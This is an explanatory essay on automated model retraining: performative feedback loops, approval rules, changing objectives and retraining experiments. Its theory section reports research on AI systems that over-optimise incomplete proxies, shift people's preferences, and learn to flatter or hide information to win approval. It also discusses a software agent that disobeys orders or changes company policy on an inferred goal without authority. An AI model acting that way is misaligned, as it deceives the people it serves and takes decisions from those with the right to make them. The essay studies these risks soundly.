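With a = 10 and ε = 0.5, a first prediction of 10 thousand readers brings in 15 thousand. The next predictions are 15, 17.5 and 18.75, and they settle at 20. A prediction of 20 is correct, since 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20, so retraining no longer changes it. With ε = 1.2, the predictions go 10, 22, 36.4, 53.7 and, in the formula, keep growing. Feedback can also be negative, as when a forecast of light traffic attracts drivers to a road. With ε = −0.5, the predictions go 10, 5, 7.5, 6.25 and settle near 6.7.

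Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out when repeated retraining settles in general. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. Their condition is

ε < γ / β

Here ε limits how far the data move when the model's parameters move by one unit, γ is the loss's minimum curvature as the parameters vary, and β limits how quickly the loss's slope changes as the parameters or the data vary. If the condition holds, retraining leads to a single stable point, a model that would be reproduced by retraining on the data that result from its use. For the newspaper's squared error, γ and β are both 2, so ε must be below 1. If the loss lacks the required curvature or smoothness, or ε is too large, retraining may never settle.

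Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) explain in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*. In the newspaper example, the distance halves each time. Retraining reaches the stable point exactly only in the limit, so in practice engineers stop when the updates become smaller than a chosen tolerance, according to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026). Releasing the model after every small update works well when feedback is weak, but when feedback is strong, collecting more data before each release leads to the stable point faster.

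The stable point need not be the best one. In the newspaper example it is also the most accurate, but Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show how the two can differ. Their arithmetic also fits a company that gives better service to subscribers it expects to renew. Suppose half the subscribers are keen, and that with equal service 70% of the keen ones and 30% of the others would renew. The model predicts a renewal rate of 0.5 + θ for keen subscribers and 0.5 − θ for the rest. Giving better service to subscribers with higher predicted rates widens the gap between the groups, so the actual rates are 0.5 ± (0.2 + 0.2θ).

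Retraining settles at θ = 0.2 / (1 − 0.2) = 0.25, where the model predicts renewal rates of 75% and 25% for the two groups and both predictions are correct. Yet the average squared error is lowest at θ = 0.2 / (1 − 2 × 0.2) = 0.33, where it is 0.183, compared with 0.188 at θ = 0.25. The model then predicts 83% and 17%, but 77% and 23% renew. These exaggerated predictions lower the error because they push the groups' renewal rates closer to 100% and 0%, where outcomes are easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this "steering", as opposed to learning. Half of all subscribers renew in either case, so the lower error doesn't help a company that wants more renewals.

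Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and best models are close together when feedback is weak and the loss is well behaved. A company cannot easily tell from its own logs whether its stable model is close to the best one, because the stable model already fits the data collected while it is in use. Retraining returns the same model, and a detector that checks for rising errors finds none. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this to an echo chamber. To find a better model, the company has to try a different one on real people.

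Decision thresholds cause a different problem. Suppose half of a group of subscribers cancel without a discount and 20% cancel with one, and the model offers a discount when the predicted risk is above 0.31, as before. A model trained on a month without discounts predicts 50%, so the whole group gets the offer and 20% cancel. The next version, trained on that month, predicts 20%, so nobody gets the offer and half cancel. The predictions keep alternating between 50% and 20% because a tiny change in the score near 0.31 makes the outcome jump, and no finite ε can bound the size of that jump relative to the change in score.

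Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, point to such a jump among school students in Wisconsin, whose chance of graduating changes abruptly at the score below which they get extra help. Researchers have also simulated feedback loops in hospitals and measured one in house prices.

Farina and Perdomo prove that a mixture of models can be stable however people respond to its predictions. The company keeps every version produced by a "no-regret" algorithm, meaning one whose average loss comes to match that of the best single model in hindsight, and picks one at random each time it makes a prediction. Any advantage a single replacement would have had on the resulting data is limited to a margin that shrinks as the updates accumulate. With some common loss functions, halving that margin can take four times as many updates. The proof does not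 show that the mixture is the best choice, and the product manager has to approve a collection of old versions instead of one new one.

Retraining on all past data is one such algorithm for squared error. In the discount example it produces predictions of 50%, 35%, 30%, 35%, 32%, 30% and so on, which settle near the threshold of 31%. But the group still gets the discount in some months and not in others, and 31% is never the true cancellation rate. An uplift model would avoid the loop by estimating the 50% and the 20% separately, but it needs randomised offers.

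Training on all past data also conflicts with the window formula, under which a company would drop older data when the world drifts. Farina and Perdomo assume that the way people respond to models stays fixed, so their guarantee does not hold if a rival's launch changes that response. A company whose data have shifted therefore needs to find out whether its own model caused the shift before it decides how much past data to keep.

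### When every update passes its test

Testing each new version before release can fail as a safeguard even if every test works as intended. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied automatic rules for approving changes to diagnostic software. They judged each version by its sensitivity, the share of ill patients it flags, and its specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. A new version could be up to 5 percentage points worse on one measure if it was better on the other.

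Suppose the first version of a model has 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity. One update lowers sensitivity by 2.5 points and raises specificity by 1.25, and the next does the reverse. Each update is acceptable, but both measures are now 78.75%, and after eight such updates both are 75%. Drug researchers call this gradual decline "bio-creep", and it can happen when each new drug has to be only nearly as good as the one before.

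Feng and colleagues simulated 200 rounds of proposals that worsened in this way. Under a rule that compared each proposal only with the latest approved version, sensitivity fell to 71.5% and specificity to 71.9%, from nearly 79% on both in the first version. Wrong approvals also accumulate by chance over many tests, just as false drift alarms do.

Their main remedy is to compare each proposal with every version approved so far. If it is compared only with the original, later improvements can disappear unnoticed. In a simulation where proposals alternately improved and worsened, both measures ended at about 75% when proposals were compared only with the original, against 80% under the full comparison. They also set an error budget, which limits the expected number of bad approvals within a moving period. Each test uses up part of the budget, and a variant of the method returns some of it when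 a version proves clearly better. With these safeguards, both measures stayed at about 78% in the simulation of steady decline.

The safeguards delay good updates. When every proposed update was a large improvement, sensitivity averaged 75.3% over the run under the stricter rule, compared with 77.1% when an update only had to pass a test against the latest version.

Tests can also mislead because engineers often try many candidates on the same validation data and release the best, whose score is partly luck. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, measured how often an apparent gain failed to appear on separate data. Across five collections of datasets, 12.5% to 25.6% of the updates that an "accept any gain" rule let through matched or underperformed the old model. For apparent gains of half a percentage point or less, the share was 38% to 64%.

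Sunaryono's alternative splits the data into three parts, uses two to select a candidate and the third to test it, then rotates the roles. It accepts the update only if a cautious estimate of the gain exceeds a minimum. The method cut the share of false improvements to at most 1.7%. It tests one update on one measure, so a company would still need to watch for losses on other measures and across a series of releases.

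*Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) considers a series of updates to software that analyses experiments, for instance to decide whether to launch a product, and that keeps revising its own methods. Before each release, a test runs the new version, with its methods frozen, on simulated experiments in which the right answer is not to launch. That version is released only if its rate of false launches is reliably below a limit. The chance of ever releasing a version above the limit stays below a preset figure, however many updates there are. The guarantee covers only the simulated conditions, which people have to choose well.

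Changing conditions are the hardest case for approval rules. Feng and colleagues' guarantees hold only if the ranking of versions stays fairly constant. In a simulation where the ranking kept changing, their error-budget rule averaged 69% on both measures, while never updating averaged 71%. A follow-up, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), presents rules for shifting data. Feng and colleagues note that no fully automatic rule in their study could control errors indefinitely without becoming very slow to approve good changes. They suggest experts do a full review every couple of years and leave the updates in between to an automatic rule.

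## Theory: what happens when the objective itself changes

An approval rule tests each new version of a model against a measure chosen in advance, and retraining optimizes the model for a goal also chosen in advance. Neither shows whether the company still wants the same thing.

The costs of errors give the simplest example. Suppose that failing to offer a discount to a subscriber who is about to leave (a miss) costs the company 5, and giving a needless discount (a false alarm) costs 1. If a subscriber has probability p of leaving, giving her the discount costs (1 − p) × 1 on average, and withholding it costs p × 5. The company should give it when

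(1 − p) × 1 < p × 5

which means when p is above 1/6. In general, the decision threshold is

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

With the earlier figures of $15.52 for a needless discount and $34.48 for a missed leaver, this gives 0.31, as before.

Now suppose the company runs short of cash and decides that the two errors are equally bad, at a cost of 1 each. The threshold rises to 1/2. For a subscriber with a 30% chance of leaving, a discount cost 0.7 on average under the old costs and withholding it cost 1.5, so the company should have offered it. A discount still costs 0.7, but withholding it now costs only 0.3, so the company should no longer offer it. If the company has 1,000 such subscribers and keeps using the old rule, its errors cost 700 instead of 300, even though the model's estimate of 30% is exactly right.

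### Why no detector responds

Monitors without labels miss pure concept drift because the inputs do not change. The cash shortage changes the company's costs but not its subscribers, so the labels do not change either, and even a detector that uses labels is no more likely to raise an alarm than before. Retraining uses the same records and the goal that engineers specified, so until somebody edits that goal, it produces the old model again, apart from differences due to random variation in the data.

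If the world happens to change in the same month as the objective, a drift alarm may go off, but retraining would correct the probabilities and leave the old costs in place.

The data also change once somebody acts on the new objective. When the threshold rises from 17% to 50%, subscribers whose risk falls between the two stop getting discounts, more of them leave, and a detector may report concept drift. If software responds by rolling back the latest change, it restores the old objective.

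Automatic approval tests can also block the correction. Suppose 100 of 600 subscribers are about to leave. A broad model catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 150 others, while a cautious model catches 50 and wrongly flags 25. Under the old costs, 5 for each missed leaver and 1 for each false flag, the broad model's errors cost 10 × 5 + 150 = 200 and the cautious model's cost 50 × 5 + 25 = 275. If both kinds of error now cost 1, the totals are 160 and 75. A test that still used the old costs would reject the cautious model, although its errors now cost less than half as much as the broad model's.

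### When a new threshold is enough

Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, designed a method for changes of this kind. They plot the share of leavers that each model catches against the share of stayers that it wrongly flags. Only models on the outer edge of the plot can be the best choice at some combination of costs and cancellation rates, so the company keeps those and discards the rest. When costs change, it calculates

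slope = (cost of a false alarm × share who stay) / (cost of a miss × share who leave)

and picks the model where a line of that slope touches the edge. In the example the slope rises from 1 to 5. The line joining the two models has a slope of 1.6, so the company should switch to the cautious one once a miss costs less than about 3.1 times as much as a false alarm. Managers who disagree about the exact costs may still agree on which side of 3.1 the ratio lies.

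Provost and Fawcett use fraud detection as an example of a field where costs change with staffing and reimbursement. They argue that in many fields nobody can specify future costs precisely, which is a reason to keep several models instead of choosing a single best one.

For a single model that outputs probabilities, *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) recommends training on the data as they come and applying the costs of errors only when making decisions. Elkan argues that changing the mix of training examples to reflect those costs has little effect on standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods. The widely used library scikit-learn can tune the decision threshold after training, as its *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning* explains. Its default threshold is 0.5, so a company that accepts the default in effect treats the two kinds of error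 as equally costly.

A new threshold works only if the scores near it are calibrated. The company may have checked that one in six subscribers with a score of 1/6 leave, but never checked the scores near 1/2 because no decision depended on them. Pool Adjacent Violators can repair the scores using recent outcomes. It sorts subscribers by score and merges neighbouring groups whose actual rates are in the wrong order. If subscribers scoring 0.4 leave at a rate of 50% and an equal number scoring 0.5 leave at 40%, both groups get a new score of 0.45. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* describes the result as an "omnipredictor", a single predictor that serves many decision tasks. For each of these tasks, it does about as well as any other correction that keeps the scores in order.

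*Omnipredictors* (2021) introduced the idea of training one predictor and choosing the loss afterwards, without looking at the data again. If the predictor gave the true probabilities, this would work for any loss. A learned omnipredictor is only guaranteed to do almost as well as the best model in a chosen family, for every loss in a chosen class. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (2025) presents this as an alternative to training a new model for each loss. Every loss must concern the outcome the model already predicts.

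### When the company needs new data

A new target changes the outcome the model predicts. If the company wants to know who will cancel within a year instead of thirty days, engineers can relabel old records, but the newest ones with a full year of data will be a year old.

Relabelling cannot help a company that wants to know which customers will stay because of a discount. Suppose 60% of one group leave without a discount and 58% leave with one, while in a second group 30% leave without it and 10% leave with it. The discount keeps 2 people in every 100 in the first group and 20 in the second. Any threshold on cancellation risk low enough to include the second group also includes the first. The scores rank the groups in the wrong order for the new purpose, even if they are well calibrated.

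The company therefore needs a large randomised trial. If about 20% of subscribers cancel, comparing 400 who get the discount with 400 who do not gives a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points. Reducing it to 1 point takes about 12,000 in each arm, and the company needs that many for each kind of subscriber it wants to treat differently. Software can run the trial once somebody has asked the new question.

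### Objectives that leave something out

Companies often change an objective because the first version left something out, as when hospitals used patients' costs as a proxy for how ill they were. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare objectives to contracts, which economists have long regarded as incomplete. The people who draft a contract cannot foresee every situation, and covering every one they can foresee would cost too much. Some things that matter cannot be verified. Sometimes the parties leave gaps on purpose and plan to renegotiate when they know more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find parallels to all of this in the design of objectives, and conclude that errors in specifying them are routine and largely unavoidable.

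People cope with incomplete contracts by filling in unwritten terms. Someone hired to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase, although the contract doesn't mention vases. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes gets no reward for avoiding it. Similarly, an employee who hands out discounts might stop and ask when she hears that the company can't pay its suppliers, but a churn model will go on recommending discounts.

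*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies how much harm can result when a system's objective omits something a person values. In its model, a person values L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs. The system's proxy objective covers only J of these attributes (J < L), and the system keeps increasing it as far as resources allow.

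Their example is a content recommender that affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The person's utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose these two start at 1 while diversity and well-being start at 7, so utility is 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, all four attributes reach 5 and utility rises to 20. But the proxy can still rise, so the system continues until revenue and engagement are at 7.07 and the other two are at zero. Utility is then 14.1, lower than at the start, although the proxy has risen the whole time.

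Their main theorem gives the conditions under which this always happens. Loosely, any large enough change to the world must be either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u is compact for every u.) If a proxy increases with the attributes it covers but omits at least one, fully optimising the proxy will then push utility below any given level, however low, provided an omitted attribute can fall far enough. In the example, the attributes cannot fall below zero, which limits the loss.

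The theorem describes a system that can trade every attribute against the others and never stops optimising. A churn model that only selects who gets a fixed discount can do much less damage. The theorem is more relevant to a system that also sets prices, writes emails and chooses which articles to promote.

Small errors in a proxy can also matter. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses proxies that reward a means to a goal as if it were the goal. In its main example, even a small reward for the means can lead the system to collect that reward indefinitely and never pursue the goal. A company that rewarded its system for opened emails as well as renewals would run this kind of risk.

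### Updating the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then let the person replace the proxy at regular intervals. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because the system might sacrifice a lot of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue before anyone can react. The safest choice is then to switch the system off at once. The researchers therefore also assume that the system is "efficient", meaning that it lowers an omitted attribute only to free resources for the ones in the proxy.

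The person should then build each proxy from the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is

utility gained per unit of the attribute / resources used per unit of the attribute

In the example, the sensitivity of an attribute at level s is 1/(2s). Sensitivity is 0.5 for revenue at level 1 and 0.07 for diversity at level 7, so a proxy of revenue and engagement is right at first. When all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal and the person should stop.

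Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that updating in this way guarantees improvement up to that point, as long as the system changes the world only a little between updates. If the recommender takes a month to bring all four attributes to 5 and the person reviews it only once a year, her review will come too late. A faster system needs more frequent reviews, even if nothing outside it has changed.

The result assumes that the person can see every attribute, knows what each is worth and remains able to change the proxy. Real people are less certain, and some revise their criteria while they are grading a model's outputs. Maier, Maier and David argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) that nobody can know in advance the point at which further optimisation becomes harmful. That point is easy to find in the recommender example only because the example includes a formula for what the person wants.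 Maier and colleagues want a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) places Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper among several works that discuss such limits.

### Preferences that the system changes

The discussion so far has assumed that the system does not affect what the person wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its model, each action can change both the state of the world and the preferences by which the person judges later actions.

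They give the example of Bob, who does not want a recommender to show him conspiracy theories. The first one is worth −100 to him, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later one is worth +100. A system that adds up Bob's reactions as they occur will show him conspiracy theories if it plans at least three steps ahead, because −100 + 100 + 100 is positive. A system that judges everything by Bob's original preferences avoids this, but if he was already a conspiracy theorist when it learned them, it will keep him one. Periodic retraining may not change this, because he will state the same preference each time.

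A discount programme could do something similar. If subscribers learn to wait for an offer before they renew, the programme has created a real demand for discounts. New data would confirm that demand, but could not be used to settle whether the company should have encouraged it.

Planning over a shorter period removes some incentives to influence people but creates others. A system that looks only one step ahead will choose clickbait, for example, because it raises clicks today and damages trust only later. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to define the system's goal when preferences change, and find faults in all of them. The strictest requires that the person would prefer the system's behaviour to having no system, under every set of preferences they might come to hold. In Bob's case, no action by the system meets this requirement. Somebody has to choose which of a person's preferences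 count, which Carroll and colleagues call a normative choice.

### The case for automating the objective

The company could give software a broad goal, such as profit, and let it run experiments continuously. These would soon show that cancellation risk is a poor guide to who responds to a discount, and the software could drop the old target before the head of subscriptions noticed. Many apparent changes of objective are discoveries of a better proxy for the same goal, and software may find such proxies faster than people do.

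The system at YouTube is good evidence for this. Wang and colleagues report that its improvements beat 64% of the launches engineers had made by hand over six months when measured across YouTube, and 73% when measured on the relevant part of the site. In two weeks it found reward settings that improved both measures, which engineers had tried and failed to do for several months. Its language models cost about $20,000 over six months.

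In economic theory, when a contract cannot cover everything, the best arrangement may be to sell the firm to the agent, who then has a stake in all the consequences. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest an equivalent for AI. A system that labels photographs on a social network might earn rewards for the network's growth and advertising revenue as well as for accuracy, and lose rewards for bad publicity.

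Experiments measure what a policy does, but not how much the company should value the results. Suppose one discount policy keeps 100 more subscribers than another and costs $15,000 more. The first policy is $5,000 better if each subscriber is worth $200, but $5,000 worse if each is worth $100. A longer experiment could show how much subscribers pay in later years, but not how much weight the company, which is short of cash, should give to that revenue. Long-term results also arrive slowly, so the system needs early proxies for them, and these can also omit things that matter. Wang and colleagues expect engineers to spend more of their time on ethical limits and long-term aims as the agents take over the modelling.

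Software could instead infer the goal from people's feedback. Suppose a manager who reviews discounts starts rejecting them for subscribers at 30% risk. She would reject 10% of these discounts by mistake under the old costs, and 90% under equal costs. If the software initially assigns a 5% probability to equal costs, it should raise that to 32% after one rejection, 81% after two and 97% after three. It could then adjust the threshold before anyone told the engineers about the change.

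*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a person whose orders reflect her goal but are sometimes mistaken. It proves that a robot that correctly infers the goal from her orders and acts on its best estimate does at least as well, on average, as one that always obeys. The two robots behave identically only if the person never errs.

The proof assumes that the robot's model of the person is right and that her goal stays fixed. If the discount system had counted 50 earlier approvals as evidence for the old costs, it would need about 50 rejections to return to its starting belief. To react faster, it has to forget old feedback, and how quickly it should forget depends on how often the company's goals change. The system may also lack information that matters to the manager. If she rejected the discounts because those subscribers had complained about getting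 too many emails, a system without data on complaints could wrongly infer that the costs had changed. Milli and colleagues found that a robot whose model omits such features obeys too little, and can do worse than one that always obeys. They recommend erring on the side of obedience for now.

Models can also learn to manipulate feedback. Carroll and colleagues warn that training language models on people's ratings may reward flattering people or hiding information from them, since both can win approval.

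The most direct solution is to let an AI agent read the company's plans. The budget and meeting minutes may describe the cash shortage plainly, while no detector on subscriber data can respond to it. An agent could notice the new priority, calculate the threshold, test it on past data and prepare the change the same afternoon. This would fix the common problem of nobody telling the engineers. It would work less well where plans conflict or are still drafts. For example, the finance director may want equal costs while the head of subscriptions has promised the board more subscribers. An agent can report both positions and still not know which one the company will adopt.

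### Inferring a goal and having the authority to adopt it

A system that assigns a 97% probability to the manager wanting equal costs has good evidence about her wishes, but it has no more authority to change company policy than a clerk who has made the same guess.

In the example of 1,000 subscribers at 30% risk, however, waiting for permission costs an extra 400 for each round of discounts under the old rule, and Milli and colleagues' theorem supports acting on the inferred goal. But the theorem assumes that one person already has a goal for the robot to discover. In the dispute between finance and subscriptions, the company has no settled goal until someone with the authority to choose one does so, and that person also has to answer for the result.

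Zhou, Chen and He (2026) argue in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* that before optimising, a system or the people who run it must determine which objectives apply and who authorises them. They treat asking for clarification and referring a case to a person as actions that the system should weigh alongside the others. After the manager's first rejection, when the belief in equal costs is only 32%, asking her is probably better than guessing.

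Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on a model by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, who distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the capacity to put the decision into practice. If nobody has told the head of subscriptions which costs the model's objective uses, she keeps her formal authority over that objective but cannot exercise it. Close control also has a drawback in Aghion and Tirole's model, because an agent has less reason to gather information if a well-informed superior may overrule it.

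A company can delegate part of the decision in advance. The head of subscriptions might let software set the cost of a miss anywhere between three and seven times the cost of a false alarm, which allows thresholds from 1/8 to 1/4. A software agent that had read the budget could then move the threshold within that range on its own. Equal costs would require a threshold of 1/2, which is outside the range, so the agent would have to ask her before making that change.

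## Controlled experiments on automated retraining

To test a retraining policy, researchers replay old or artificial data as if it were arriving live, let the policy decide when to retrain, and score the predictions. If the drift is artificial, they know exactly when it began, which a company rarely knows about drift in its own data. They also have to choose how to score the predictions before the experiment starts, and that choice sets part of the model's objective.

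### Schedules and alarms

In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) ran 3,933 tests of this kind, comparing three retraining policies with never retraining. One policy retrained on a fixed schedule, another when the recent error rate passed a threshold, and the third when ADWIN, the detector with the growing window, raised an alarm about the errors. Each policy could retrain at most 5, 10 or 20 times. Training and releasing a new model took 3 to 2,050 time steps, during which the old model stayed in use and no other retraining could start.

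The artificial streams contained 10,000 examples, one per time step. Halfway through, the link between inputs and outcomes changed abruptly, changed gradually over 1,000 examples, or began switching between the old pattern and a new one every 1,000 examples. Dasari also added artificial drift to streams of 50,000 real records, in which the model had to spot attacks on a computer network or predict loan defaults.

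The choice of policy hardly mattered in tests where the model learned incrementally, with a small update after every example. On the artificial data, accuracy after the drift averaged 77.1% with scheduled retraining, 77.2% with retraining triggered by either kind of alarm, and 77.4% with no retraining. Dasari had decided in advance to ignore differences of less than 2 percentage points, and none of the 54 comparisons between policies passed both this test and a second test of size. On the loan data, accuracy was slightly higher without retraining (71.5%) than with the schedule (70.2%). Each full retraining used a small sample of recent loans and discarded some of what the model had learned.

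Without incremental learning, the policies differed widely. The table gives accuracy after the drift on the artificial data.

| Policy | Abrupt drift | Gradual drift | Recurring drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| No retraining | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The schedule outperformed both alarms under abrupt and gradual drift. The alarms did better only when old patterns recurred, because a schedule coincides with the switches between patterns only by chance. Even then, the error threshold's 4.1-point lead was not statistically significant after Dasari corrected for the number of comparisons (p = 0.14). The schedule also had the best average on both sets of real records, but this evidence is weaker because each set provided only three streams.

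The alarm-based policies did worse mainly because they used their retraining budgets poorly. The artificial task had a normal error rate of 23.8%, and the error-threshold policy retrained when the rate over the last 200 predictions passed 27%. If errors are independent, about one such window in eight will pass 27% by chance. When retraining was quick, the policy retrained an average of 11.7 times before the drift, which used up its budget, and never retrained afterward. Its accuracy under abrupt drift was 49.3%, about the same as never retraining. When releases were slow, further false alarms had no effect while a retraining was in progress, so some of the budget was left for the real drift and accuracy rose to 71.7%.

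ADWIN, by contrast, used only 30% of its budget under gradual drift, because the older and newer parts of its window never differed sharply.

Delay can also prevent some scheduled retrainings from taking place. Twenty retrainings over 10,000 examples means one every 500. If training and release take 520 steps, the next retraining comes due while the last is still in progress, so the system skips every second one and carries out only about ten.

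The experiment's design somewhat favors the evenly spread schedule. The drift always comes at the halfway point, so the schedule always has about half its retraining budget left to deal with it. Without drift, the schedule would use its whole budget for no benefit, but Dasari's main measure, accuracy after the drift, doesn't account for retrainings that a policy saves.

The results also come from a linear model that received every label immediately. Dasari expects alarms to perform worse when labels arrive late. Late labels would also delay incremental learning, because a model cannot learn from a loan until the lender knows whether the borrower has defaulted. A lender therefore cannot assume that incremental updates will make its retraining policy irrelevant, even though they did in the loan experiment.

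### Fraud data that shifted without clear harm

Dasari rejected three of five real datasets as unsuitable before the main experiment. One held 590,000 transactions, 3.5% of them fraudulent, with 428 input features. Using a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to compare the first half with the second, Dasari found that 190 features had shifted at a significance level of 0.001, when fewer than one would be expected by chance. Yet the model's performance did not fall consistently across the periods Dasari compared.

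The size of the dataset explains part of this. With about 295,000 transactions in each half, a gap of about half a percentage point between the two distributions is enough for the test to detect a shift. A company that retrained whenever its inputs shifted would have retrained here for little or no gain. Tracking errors didn't solve the problem either, because fraud was rare and the error rate was so volatile that ADWIN used its entire budget on false alarms in 51 of 54 trial settings.

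Dasari had good reason to drop the data, since an experiment on recovering from drift needs drift that does damage. But this means the main results cover only cases in which drift had harmed the model. A company does not know in advance whether a shift in its own data will do harm, and for the fraud model the best policy may have been to do nothing.

### Experiments that count the savings

Drift alarms look better when an experiment counts a skipped retraining as money saved. In *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, Rahman and Tabassum (2026) replayed lending from 2010 to 2018 using records of about 1.35 million loans. They priced a retraining at 5 units and a recalibration, which corrects the predicted probabilities without changing the model, at 1 unit. Their drift-triggered policy did nothing after a small change in the inputs, recalibrated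 after a moderate change if the probabilities had become inaccurate, and retrained after a large change.

Each model's AUC measures how well it ranked borrowers by risk. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen borrower who repays, so random scores would give an AUC of 0.5. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted and actual default rates. Volatility is the average year-to-year change in AUC plus the average year-to-year change in calibration error.

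| Policy | AUC | Calibration error | Volatility | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.042 | 9 |
| Retrain every year on the last three years | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.031 | 45 |
| Drift-triggered | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.029 | 12 |

The drift-triggered policy achieved about 62% of the AUC gain from yearly retraining, at 27% of the cost. One retraining and two recalibrations account for 7 of its 12 cost units, and initial training probably accounts for the other 5. Yearly retraining is better for a lender that cares most about ranking borrowers, but one that cares most about steady performance might prefer the drift-triggered policy. Rahman and Tabassum chose their settings with steady performance in mind.

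The researchers also chose the costs themselves. If retraining cost 1 unit, the same as recalibration, yearly retraining would cost 9 units and the drift-triggered policy 4, and the case for accepting a lower AUC would be much weaker.

The result for volatility is fragile. Rahman and Tabassum compared 23 distinct policies on the same nine years and selected the least volatile one that cost no more than 15 units. A neighbouring policy with one fewer recalibration had a volatility of 0.035, which is worse than never updating. The margins of error for yearly retraining and the drift-triggered policy overlap widely. Rahman and Tabassum also assumed in their replay that a lender knows the outcomes of one year's loans in time to update the model for the next, but many real loans take longer than that to default.

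Katalay, Dimandja and Masakuna (2025), in *A Multi-Criteria Automated MLOps Pipeline for Cost-Effective Cloud-Based Classifier Retraining*, also found that retraining in response to alarms saves money. Their system combined six signs of drift into a weighted score and retrained the classifier when the score passed a threshold. Across seven datasets it averaged 75% accuracy, the same as retraining on a fixed schedule, with 1.4 retrainings instead of 3 and a computing cost of 108 instead of 161. The score counts the size of a change in accuracy but not its direction, so an improvement pushes the system towards retraining just as a decline does. People had to set the weights, which determine how much a shift in the inputs counts relative to a loss of accuracy.

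These findings conflict less than they seem to. In many tests, Dasari's alarms also used fewer retrainings than the budget allowed, but the experiment ranked policies by accuracy alone. On the loan data, ADWIN was only 1.2 points less accurate than the schedule, a loss some lenders would accept to have fewer releases to check.

### Telling a policy what to improve

A policy can also learn from experience when retraining pays. Valli V and Ji (2026), in *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining*, used DARE, their framework for replaying data, to compare a learned policy called LinUCB with simpler ones on about 120,000 flights in order of date. The underlying model predicted which flights would arrive more than 15 minutes late, as about 17.5% of them did. After every 200 flights, the learned policy either left the model alone or updated it on the new batch. It estimated the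 reward for each choice from the current signs of drift and performance, with a bonus for choices it had little experience of. Loosely, the reward was

improvement in the chosen measure − running time − a charge for updating + a bonus for waiting when drift is low

For the main test, Valli V and Ji chose F1 as the measure. It combines precision with recall, the share of late flights that the model catches:

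F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The learned policy updated the model about 9 times and reached an average F1 of 0.21. Updating after every tenth batch gave 0.17 and took more than eight times as much computing time. An alarm that required high drift in three successive batches gave 0.15. A schedule with about as few updates as the learned policy also did worse, so the policy's advantage did not come only from updating less often.

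Valli V and Ji then ran the policy on the same data with two rewards that differed in one term. With a reward for improving accuracy, the policy made about 169 updates and F1 was 0.18. With a reward for improving F1, it made about 8 updates and F1 was 0.23.

Accuracy is a poor guide here because most flights are on time. A model that predicts "on time" for every flight is 82.5% accurate but catches no late flights, so its F1 is zero. Valli V and Ji chose F1 because they knew people cared about the late flights, which the policy could not have learned from its reward. They also judged both versions by F1, which favours the one rewarded for F1. The experiment shows that the choice of reward matters, but an airline would still have to work out which errors cost it most.

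The underlying model was barely better than chance. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of late and on-time flights that a model identifies correctly, so guessing scores 0.5. The model scored 0.506 with the learned policy and 0.509 with updates after every tenth batch. This reverses the order of the two policies, although the difference is small enough to be noise. F1 is also an unsafe objective, because a model that predicts "late" for every flight has a precision of 17.5% and a recall of 100%, which gives an F1 of 0.30, higher than any policy achieved.

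The study has no usable comparison with leaving the model alone. The row for that option shows zero on every measure, including balanced accuracy, where even a constant prediction scores 0.5.

Whether a model appears to have deteriorated can depend on which reasonable measure is used. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* uses hospital data to replay six years of a model's predictions of which emergency patients will need a bed. Without retraining, the model's AUC averaged 0.875, slightly better than the 0.860 in training, but its average daily error in the number of beds rose from 0.04 to 7.42.

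AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose 100 patients arrive, 20 need beds, and the scores rise so that they add up to 25 but stay in the same order. AUC stays the same, but the hospital prepares five beds too many. Some increase in the error in the predicted total was to be expected, because a model's predicted total usually matches the actual total closely on its training data. Retraining every six months raised AUC to 0.893, and every three months gave 0.892. A detector that tracked AUC would have missed the problem with beds, so somebody at the hospital has to tell the engineers that the number of beds matters.

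### Retraining on outcomes that the model has changed

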